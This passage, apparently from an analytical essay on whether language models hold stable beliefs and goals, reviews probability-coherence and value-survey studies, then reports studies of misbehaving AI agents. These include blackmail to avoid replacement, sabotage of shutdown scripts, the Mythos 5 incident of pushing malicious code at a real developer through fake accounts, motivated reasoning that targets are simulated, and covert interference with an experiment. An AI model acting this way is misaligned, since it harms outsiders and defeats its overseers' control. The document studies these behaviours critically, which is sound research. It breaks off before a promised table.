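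$$RR_F = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ points to the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid F \text{ points to the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the feature makes no difference. Order had the largest effect of the three shortcuts in every model. For Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2, so the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model favoured. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and slightly lower for word association. The ratio for the models' own figures rose with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models.

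When a model's population estimates for two cities are imprecise, guessing that the better-known city is larger is sensible, because fame is evidence of size. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to rely on their own estimates when those were accurate and far apart, and on shortcuts such as fame when they weren't. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made no such distinction, and often followed a shortcut even when their estimates were good.

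This excuse doesn't apply to the order of the options. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, and a model that picks whichever of the Danube and the Nile is named first gives contradictory answers. Even if writers tended to name the longer river first, that would be weak evidence compared with the river lengths already available to the model.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. In many of the reasoning traces, though, the model seemed to choose an answer and then produce figures to support it.

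Stereotypes are a more harmful shortcut, because they replace facts about a person with assumptions about that person's group. Lee and colleagues tested models on BBQ, which measures whether they rely on stereotypes. Look-alike text reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94 to 60.5 per cent and DeepSeek R1's from 93 to 33.7. The paper attributes these drops to random text, but in its results a random document lowered the scores only to 90 and 87.

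In medicine, it is often unclear which details about a patient are irrelevant. A patient's sex, for example, affects the likelihood of many diseases, so a model is sometimes right to change its advice when the sex changes. In the comparison with matched paraphrases, swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed hardly more answers than paraphrasing did. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, added typing errors, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic phrasing to patients' messages, which made models more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home.

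Typing errors and tone can carry medical information. Sudden trouble with writing can be a sign of a stroke, and a frightened tone may mean that the pain is severe. But both would be reasons for more caution, and the models' advice became less cautious. This information therefore can't justify the shift, though it might justify telling more of these patients to see a doctor.

As with leaky wording, a tester can explain the cue away in the prompt, for example by saying that the patient typed on a phone with a cracked screen.

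## Tests for one belief or value behind many answers

Most of the experiments so far change one prompt and compare the responses. A tester can also ask many questions about the same matter and check whether a single belief or value would explain all the answers. Suppose the office manager asks the assistant how likely an auditor is to request the old reports, then offers it a bet at even odds that the auditor will request them. If both answers come from one estimate, an assistant that calls the request very unlikely should decline the bet.

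### Beliefs as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. On Daniel Dennett's version, any system that we can predict well by assuming it is rational is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that the view demands little, since no particular neuron has to store the belief and the system need not be intelligent or conscious. The view therefore suits experimenters, who can observe what a model does even when they disagree about what goes on inside it.

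Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because neither alone predicts much behaviour. If an assistant feeds reports into a shredder, it may want them gone, or it may want them kept and mistake the shredder for a scanner. We can tell which is true only from its behaviour in other situations.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour follows from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. Simplicity matters because an observer could otherwise explain any behaviour by inventing a new desire for each response. Goldstein and Lederman don't think a model as a whole meets this standard, because its behaviour varies too much between contexts.

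Some philosophers doubt that producing text counts as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. But the user sets a coding agent's goal, and each session starts without memories of the last. Training may also have given the agent a patchwork of habits instead of an ordered set of goals.

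Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change to a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its responses as steps toward one goal. They reply that each conversation might contain a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or one hidden goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the outputs, some of which would then be lies.

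Both replies could explain too much. If every conversation contains a new agent, a tester can excuse any contradiction between two conversations. A hidden goal of pleasing the user is also hard to refute, because almost any answer might please somebody. Either reply is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which answers would count against it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into a prediction test. They inferred a single number, $z$, from some of a model's answers about a case and checked whether it predicted the model's other answers about that case. The number lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief in a claim, such as that a patient has kidney disease.

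Without further limits the test would be too easy. The digits of a single long decimal could list all of a model's answers in code, so some number always "predicts" them. Smolin and Wilder therefore restricted how each answer could depend on $z$. For a yes-or-no decision, their main equation is

$$\log\frac{P(a_{ij}=1\mid z_i)}{P(a_{ij}=0\mid z_i)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z_i}{1-z_i},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

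Here $a_{ij}$ is the model's decision about case $i$ in response to prompt $j$, where 1 means yes. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The two constants depend only on the prompt, so only $z_i$ can explain why the model treats one patient differently from another.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1.39 and $\beta$ is 2 for a prompt that asks whether to screen a patient. The model then recommends screening 20 per cent of the time when $z$ is 0.2, half the time when $z$ is one third, and 80 per cent of the time when $z$ is 0.5, so its decision threshold is one third. If $\alpha$ were 6.93 and $\beta$ were 10, the threshold would be the same, but the model would almost never recommend screening at 0.2 and almost always would at 0.5. When a prompt asks for a probability instead, the model's stated probabilities are assumed in the equations to scatter around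 $z$.

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, models judged from a short medical profile whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they read about two conditions in a social science experiment and predicted which would produce the higher average result. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, separately and at temperature 1.

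| What the prompt asks for | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| A probability as a number | 1 |
| One of five ranges of probability | 1 |
| A rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 1 |
| A decision, with no rule for making it | 1 |
| A decision, given a probability threshold | 4 |
| A decision, given the costs of each kind of error | 4 |
| Whether to accept a bet | 4 |

The last three rows present the same problem in different terms. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. A bet that wins $r$ points if the patient has it and loses one point otherwise is worth accepting, on average, when $rp > 1-p$. Screening is worthwhile under the same condition if missing a sick patient costs $r$ times as much as screening a healthy one. Both amount to

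$$p>\frac{1}{r+1}$$

Smolin and Wilder set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that maximises its average payoff should therefore make the same decision whether the prompt states a threshold of 10 per cent, penalises one error nine times as heavily as the other, or offers a bet at nine to one.

They fitted the equations on some of the cases and made predictions for others. They inferred $z$ from the three answers about probability to predict the 13 decisions, and also used the decisions to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains. For less capable models it was much lower, and their decisions rose only weakly and noisily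 with $z$. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the curves bend more freely, barely changed the predictions.

For the strongest models, equations fitted to two of the three ways of presenting a decision predicted answers to the third, and equations fitted to two domains predicted answers in the remaining one. A single stated probability also summarized the belief well. In the best models, it had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

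Weaker models were more affected by how the same decision was presented, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described in other terms. This effect largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the paper compares closely, whose thresholds also came closest to the ones in the prompts. Its decisions largely stayed the same across equivalent descriptions of the payoffs and changed when the payoffs did, which is evidence of both invariance and dependence. Smolin and Wilder don't call the weaker models' caution irrational, since a reluctance to take risks could explain it.

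However, all 16 prompts contain the same description of the case, so the results don't show which parts of that description determine the belief. A program that scored each player's guilt by how often their name appeared in the transcript would also base all 16 answers on one number. Its concordance could be nearly perfect without any understanding of the game. To rule this out, a tester would have to reword the transcripts and, separately, change the evidence in them.

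The prompts also asked the model to reason before answering. A capable model might write down an estimate each time and compare it with the stated threshold. Its answers would then be coherent even if no estimate persisted between prompts.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful term for predicting what highly capable models do in problems like these. They take no position on whether that is enough for a model to really believe something, or on whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. They accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models have beliefs, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs as people do. Each of their problems had two possible states and called for a single decision, so longer tasks remain untested.

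### Studies that find inconsistent probabilities

Several studies had less favourable results. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence with fixed sets of questions and found that it did not align with the models' behaviour in interactive settings.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when models could decline to answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. The models' stated confidence was often informative enough to support such a rule, but they kept answering even when penalties were high, and lost many points as a result.

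This result is compatible with a stable belief. Developers mostly reward models for answering, so a model might have a consistent estimate of its chances of being right but a strong habit of answering regardless. In the equation above, the habit would appear as a very low threshold. The model would still be failing to follow the instructions about penalties, and users could not rely on it to stay silent when unsure.

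*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, tests whether a model's stated beliefs include all the relevant information it used in its decision. For example, a model might give several patients the same probability of heart disease but recommend treatment for only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions must draw on information that its stated probability leaves out. The paper's measure of this omitted information was clearly above zero for both GPT and Llama models on heart-disease data.

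Smolin and Wilder applied a version of the same test and found only small violations, averaging below 5 per cent in relative terms for highly capable models. They used different models and data from the earlier study, and they tested the belief inferred from all 16 answers rather than stated beliefs. A single stated figure is a noisy and often rounded report of a belief. A model might state "20 per cent" for two patients even though its other answers consistently imply that one is at greater risk. Its decision then adds information to the stated figure, even if both come from the same belief.

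Another group of studies checks whether the probabilities a model gives follow the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent, a broader claim must be at least as probable as a narrower one that it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Models frequently broke these rules when each question came in a separate conversation, but stronger models mostly followed them within a single conversation. Consistency is easier within a single conversation partly because a model that can see its earlier answer of 70 per cent can subtract it from 100 to get the other 30.

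The paper also found that models without extended reasoning failed to revise their probabilities accurately as evidence arrived, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the exact answer. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistencies in how models represent and revise uncertain beliefs. Capability seems to help here too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared models from five families that had not yet been trained as assistants, and found that the larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more coherently.

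*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* tests the law of total probability, which connects an estimate for a whole group with estimates for its parts:

$$P(A)=\sum_k P(B_k)\,P(A\mid B_k)$$

For example, if a quarter of the old reports concern tax, and auditors request 60 per cent of tax reports and 10 per cent of the others, they request 22.5 per cent overall. An assistant that gives these figures for the parts but estimates 40 per cent for the whole violates the law of total probability. The study found that such errors were widespread. Combining a model's estimates for the parts also gave better results than asking it about the whole, so the models had relevant information that their direct answers did not reflect.

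These findings are compatible with the high concordance that Smolin and Wilder report, because concordance depends only on order. In the following invented example, the assistant answers three separate questions about each of four reports. One question includes the instruction to keep a report if the chance that an auditor will request it is at least 33 per cent.

| Report | Chance that an auditor requests it | Chance that no auditor requests it | Decision |
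|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | deletes |
| B | 20% | 70% | keeps |
| C | 45% | 45% | keeps |
| D | 80% | 15% | keeps |

The probabilities in each row don't add up to 100 per cent, so the assistant fails a test of the probability rules on every report. It also keeps report B, although its own estimate of 20 per cent is below the 33 per cent threshold. Yet all three columns fit the same ranking of the reports, from A, the least likely to be needed, to D, the most likely. A single belief therefore predicts every decision if the threshold is somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent.

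Both verdicts on these answers are correct. A reader can rely on the ranking to tell which reports will survive, but can't rely on the stated probabilities in a calculation, because they are inconsistent with one another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* similarly separates coherence between beliefs and actions from coherence among probabilities, and points out that a decision maker can act on beliefs that break the rules of probability.

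### Whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

Testers usually start a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Whether contradictory answers then count as inconsistency depends on whose beliefs are being tested. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, not to the model itself. He says this entity has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. On this view, contradictory answers from separate conversations may come from different entities, in which case they don't show that any one entity is inconsistent.

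Beckmann and Butlin report his reasons for denying that the model is the believer. A model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently across conversations. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and one processor may handle many conversations at once.

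Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, also rejects the idea that a belief belongs to a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the steps share much more than this, because a model processes each token using numbers it computed for all the earlier ones, and these numbers contain far more than the words themselves. They favour the view that a belief belongs to an individual run of a model within a conversation, but they also take seriously the idea that it belongs to a persona, a character that the model can adopt in many conversations.

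Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much a model's probability estimate depends on the conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, without asking for a number. They then drew five independent estimates of the probability from each piece. About half the variance among a model's estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences among estimates that followed the same piece.

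If a model's estimates for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, fixing the reasoning would therefore reduce it to about

$$10\times\sqrt{0.5}\approx 7$$

The reasoning a model writes thus changes its later answers, even though the evidence about the patient is the same. But answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another, so the answers depend partly on something common to all the model's conversations and partly on the particular conversation. Neither of the two models was among the strongest in the study, and the relative size of these two influences might differ in the strongest models.

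Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect a model's honesty. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, found that models' truthfulness stayed constant over an interaction in some contexts and varied with their previous answers in others. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss the second pattern.

The right unit also depends on what someone needs to predict. If the office manager opens a new conversation every morning, a belief that lasts only until the evening doesn't help predict what the assistant will do with the reports tomorrow. A researcher studying how the assistant plans a single task may care only about that conversation.

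### Surveys of values and political opinions

Values are harder to test than beliefs about kidney disease because a tester can't check them against the facts. Many early studies gave models questionnaires written for people. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues examined one of the most popular, the Political Compass Test, in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements. Most previous studies had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. When Röttger's team dropped that requirement, the models gave substantively different answers. The answers also changed with how the prompt forced a choice, how it worded the statement, and whether the models could respond at length.

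Jared Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year, in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Large models were relatively consistent on all four comparisons, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Eight of nine newer models later gave the same answers across all paraphrases in this question set.

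The choice of topics can explain part of the disagreement. A political questionnaire consists mostly of divisive statements, and Moore's team also found more inconsistency on divisive topics. An average over a broad range of topics includes many questions that almost everyone answers the same way, and a model can be stable on those just because its training text was nearly unanimous.

Averages can hide instability in another way. Ward and colleagues measured models' hostility to gay and transgender people with yes-or-no questions. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions and calculated the share of hostile answers. GPT-4 was the least hostile model, and its share varied the least. But the share can stay steady while individual answers change, because opposite changes can cancel out, as in rewording studies.

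The largest claim for coherent values comes from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives, and tried to place all the outcomes on one scale of value. Their equation for the probability that a model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

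where $\mu$ is an outcome's average value to the model, $\sigma$ measures how much that value varies, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time. The choices of larger models fitted such a scale better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Mazeika's team concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing, because GPT-4o's scale gave different weights to human lives in different countries.

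In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that the values stay the same however the question is asked, that answers on some issues predict answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They found serious failures of all three. They also showed that a model's apparent preferences between countries depend heavily on whether it may give a neutral answer.

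A forced choice can turn a slight tendency into what looks like a strong preference. Suppose a model, when free to answer as it likes, would say 95 per cent of the time that lives in two countries matter equally, and would name the same country the other 5 per cent. If the prompt forbids a neutral answer, the model might name that country almost every time. A scale fitted to those choices would predict further forced choices very well, but it would poorly predict how the model would divide medical aid if it were free to treat the countries equally.

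Averaging over the order of the options also affects the result. Mazeika's team presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, which prevents a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference. But a model that always chose the first option would then appear exactly indifferent between every two outcomes. Its combined choices would fit a scale that gives every outcome the same value, and they would contain no cycles. Khan's team treats a choice that changes with the order as a sign of instability. Reporting the two orders separately would show whether a model's indifference came from comparing the outcomes or from ignoring them.

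## Tests of goals in simulated and real tasks

Surveys of values record only a model's answers. To find out what a model would do, researchers give it tools, such as an email account, set it a long task and record its actions. Inferring a goal from those actions is harder than inferring a belief from a set of probabilities, because an action depends on both the model's goals and its beliefs.

### One action fits many beliefs and goals

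Suppose the manager asks the office assistant to free some disk space, and it deletes a report that an auditor later requests. Let $p$ be its estimate of the chance that somebody will need the report, $H$ the weight it gives to losing a report that somebody needs, and $B$ the weight it gives to the extra space. An assistant that compares the two deletes the report when

$$pH < B$$

One assistant might weight the loss of a needed report 40 times as heavily as the space ($H = 40B$), but estimate only a 1 per cent chance that anyone will need this one. Another might estimate a 50 per cent chance, but weight the loss slightly less than the space ($H = 0.8B$). In both cases $pH$ is $0.4B$, so both assistants delete the report.

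To tell them apart, a tester has to change one quantity and hold the other fixed. If the prompt adds that the auditor has already asked for the report, $p$ should rise to almost 1, and the first assistant will keep the report while the second will still delete it. This works only if the assistant believes the addition. If it thinks the remark about the auditor is a mistake, $p$ stays low, and deleting the report is no evidence that it doesn't care.

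An action may also come from habit rather than deliberation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The paper recommends testing language models in the same way, using closely related scenarios that change what the model believes.

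They also point out that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. And a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to deceive anyone.

### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. They varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and whether the model faced replacement. When the model faced both the conflict and replacement, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement.

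*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Lynch's team concluded that such behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". The comparison doesn't establish this. Without a threat or a conflict, the story contains no motive for blackmail, so a model that was only writing a plausible continuation of a thriller would also leave the executive alone.

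Another variation tested whether models resorted to blackmail to protect their assigned goal. If they did, a replacement with the same goal should remove the reason for it. When the emails described such a replacement, blackmail became less common on average, but many models still resorted to it often. Those models may have had another reason to avoid being replaced, or may have doubted that their successor would share the goal.

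A dispute about shutdown tests in the same year raised a similar problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Even when told to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini disabled the script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 9 runs without the instruction and none with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 3 runs without it and none with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

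Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the prompt's instructions conflicted, because it told the models to finish the problems but also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting it.

Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish then tested more models. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and others sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script despite explicit instructions not to, in some cases up to 97 per cent of the time. Resistance varied with how clearly the prompt stated the instruction and how strongly it evoked self-preservation. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers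 put their standing rules, than when it came from the user. This is the reverse of the intended effect, because the system prompt conventionally has more authority.

The clearer instruction weakens the case for self-preservation but can't rule it out, because a model that wanted only to finish its work would follow it, and so would an obedient model with some wish to keep running. Varying what each kind of model would lose in a shutdown is more informative, as the table shows.

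| When the shutdown happens | Model that wants to finish the problems | Model that wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last problem | resists | resists |
| After the last problem | allows it | resists |
| Before the last problem, but another program will finish the rest | allows it | resists |

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

In July 2026 a model attacked a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was measuring how well models can break into computer networks. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to retrieve protected data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the tests deliberately allowed access to the open internet and ran with some safety filters switched off.

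XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network obtained software from a public website, and submitted malicious code to an unconnected developer's project there. It used fake accounts to press for approval and continued after another developer warned that the code was malicious. The project never accepted the code. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

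Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether that mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developer was a real person outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have real consequences. Mythos 5 then resumed the task with simulated tools, so its actions affected no one.

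With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Allowing for chance, its true rate was probably at least 87 per cent. In separate runs, the researchers asked it about the situation instead of letting it carry on. With about four clarifications, it more often than not answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Further clarifications made that answer more common but did not change the attack rate.

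The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the developer was a real outsider and told the model to undo what it had done. The model continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

### Insensitivity, disbelief or a gap between judging and acting

The information that its target was real changed Mythos 5's answers, so the model had taken it in. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the model was insensitive to that information. The explicit ban also changed its behaviour in most runs, so the summary could influence its actions. The ban differed from the clarifications in form as well as content, since it had a heading in capital letters and came at the end. A tester could measure how much of the drop came from the ban's content by putting the same order in an ordinary sentence in the middle of the summary.

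The model also has an excuse, because the clarifications were in its own notes, which still listed further attacks among the next steps. An agent with contradictory notes might reasonably give more weight to the plan than to the remarks around it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that rules about scope would normally come from the user or the system prompt. But a careful agent would have resolved the contradiction before doing something that might harm a stranger.

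Indifference to strangers can't be the whole explanation either. Let $p$ now be the model's estimate of the chance that its target is real, $H$ the weight it gives to harming a real person, and $B$ the weight it gives to whatever the attack gains. A model weighing the attack this way would go ahead only if $pH < B$. According to one of the 16 clarifications, the attack would not lead to the flag. If Mythos 5 had believed this and the flag had been its only goal, $B$ would have been zero, and even a completely indifferent model would have had no reason to attack. So Mythos 5 either didn't believe that clarification, had some goal besides the flag, or wasn't weighing the attack this way at all.

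A good deal of evidence suggests that Mythos 5 did not believe the developer was real. When the researchers asked, it often said that he was simulated, and gave poor reasons. The most common, in 90 per cent of its responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. In 12 per cent, it argued that the year 2026 was a sign of a fake environment, although the year really was 2026. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

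As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more often that the developer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. Claude Opus 5 reviewed Mythos 5's tool results in these 25 runs and found evidence against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs and evidence for one in 1. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion depends on what would allow the model to continue. Anthropic found "biased reasoning" of the same kind, along with recklessness in pursuit of a task, when it investigated other incidents.

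If that is right, the model's belief depends partly on its plan, which undermines the usual method for separating beliefs from goals. In that method, a tester adds evidence that the target is real, expecting $p$ to rise, and then observes the model's behaviour. But if the model finds a new reason for disbelief whenever the evidence conflicts with its plan, $p$ may never rise for long, and the tester learns little about $H$.

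Disbelief doesn't explain why Mythos 5 attacked in cases where, asked separately, it said the attack would harm a real person. Those cases suggest a gap between the model's judgment and its actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the same pattern, often attacking in conditions where they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The two answers can differ because malicious code could harm the software's users even if the developer were simulated.

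The researchers asked whether the task was real or simulated when the task resumed, but the model could take dozens more steps before it attacked. Mythos 5's answers drifted towards "simulated" along the way, so in some runs that look like knowing harm, it may have come to believe the task was simulated before it attacked.

The question also directs the model's attention to harm, which the task does not, so a model that can identify the harm when asked may not consider it during the task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. To test for inattention, an experimenter could ask about harm in the middle of the task, leave the answer in the conversation and let the model continue. The model should then stop more often if it had overlooked the harm, but carry on if it was acting against its own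 correct judgement.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data. Smolin and Wilder found that one estimate underlies many answers, but they used problems with a single decision each. Their finding therefore doesn't conflict with a gap between a model's answers to direct questions and its behavior in tasks that take hundreds of steps.

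The replay therefore rules out the idea that the model never took in the clarifications, but it can't show how much of the behaviour came from disbelief and how much from failing to act on a correct judgement. I expect both played a part, because Mythos 5 attacked when it judged the target to be real and also became less likely to make that judgement as it went on.

### Whether signs of a test are content

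Models sometimes write that their situation looks like a test. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that the scenario was a test. The researchers didn't assign runs to these groups. A model already inclined to refuse may also be more inclined to voice suspicion, so the suspicion may not account for the whole difference.

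Whether a situation is a test is a matter of content, because it affects what an action will do. For example, malicious code in a simulation infects nobody. But a model infers that it is in a test from cues that merely often accompany tests, such as an oddly convenient email. These cues are proxies for the relevant fact, as a report's length is a proxy for its importance. A model can also react to a cue that has no value as evidence, as Mythos 5 did when it argued from the year 2026.

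Whether a model should behave differently in a simulated task depends on the goals it is supposed to have. If the only reason not to carry out an attack is that it would hurt people, that reason doesn't apply in a simulation. But if the user has also set limits, the model should respect them in a simulation too.

Even good evidence of a test may justify very little. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Suppose a model suspects a simulation in 90 per cent of tests and 0.76 per cent of real tasks, and that real tasks outnumber tests by a thousand to one. When it suspects a simulation, the chance that it is right is

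$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 1000 \times 0.0076} \approx 11\%$$

A model that felt free to do harm whenever it had this suspicion would usually be doing real harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's suspicion that its environment is simulated from its suspicion that someone is testing its conduct. The first may make the model less careful and the second more careful, so tests can overstate or understate how badly it would behave in ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs in AISI's larger evaluation, and the newer models did so much more often.

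### How much a single scenario can support

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. A striking transcript is one such anecdote. It shows that a model can produce the behaviour, but many different goals could have led to it, and the model might have behaved differently in a slightly different scenario.

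Some of the variation in later studies supports this criticism. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was hiding a payment to himself from investors. In one run, it sent misleading notices and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then disobeyed the founder by warning the investors. Someone who saw only one of these runs could have concluded that GPT-5.5 wanted to please its user, avoid wrongdoing, or expose it, depending on the run.

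The study also reports rates, which partly answer the objection to anecdotes. In a different scenario, an AI laboratory planned to remove a model's capacity for introspection, and the agent running the experiment had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, although most of them sometimes stopped or altered the experiment openly. The models therefore differed more in whether they acted openly than in whether they objected to the experiment.

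But twenty runs of one scenario don't show how the model would behave in others. The researchers also searched for scenarios that produced failures, and adjusted this one against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that Gemini's high rate and the other models' low rates may partly reflect that search.

AISI's larger evaluation used 100 different simulated challenges. Each began after several failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

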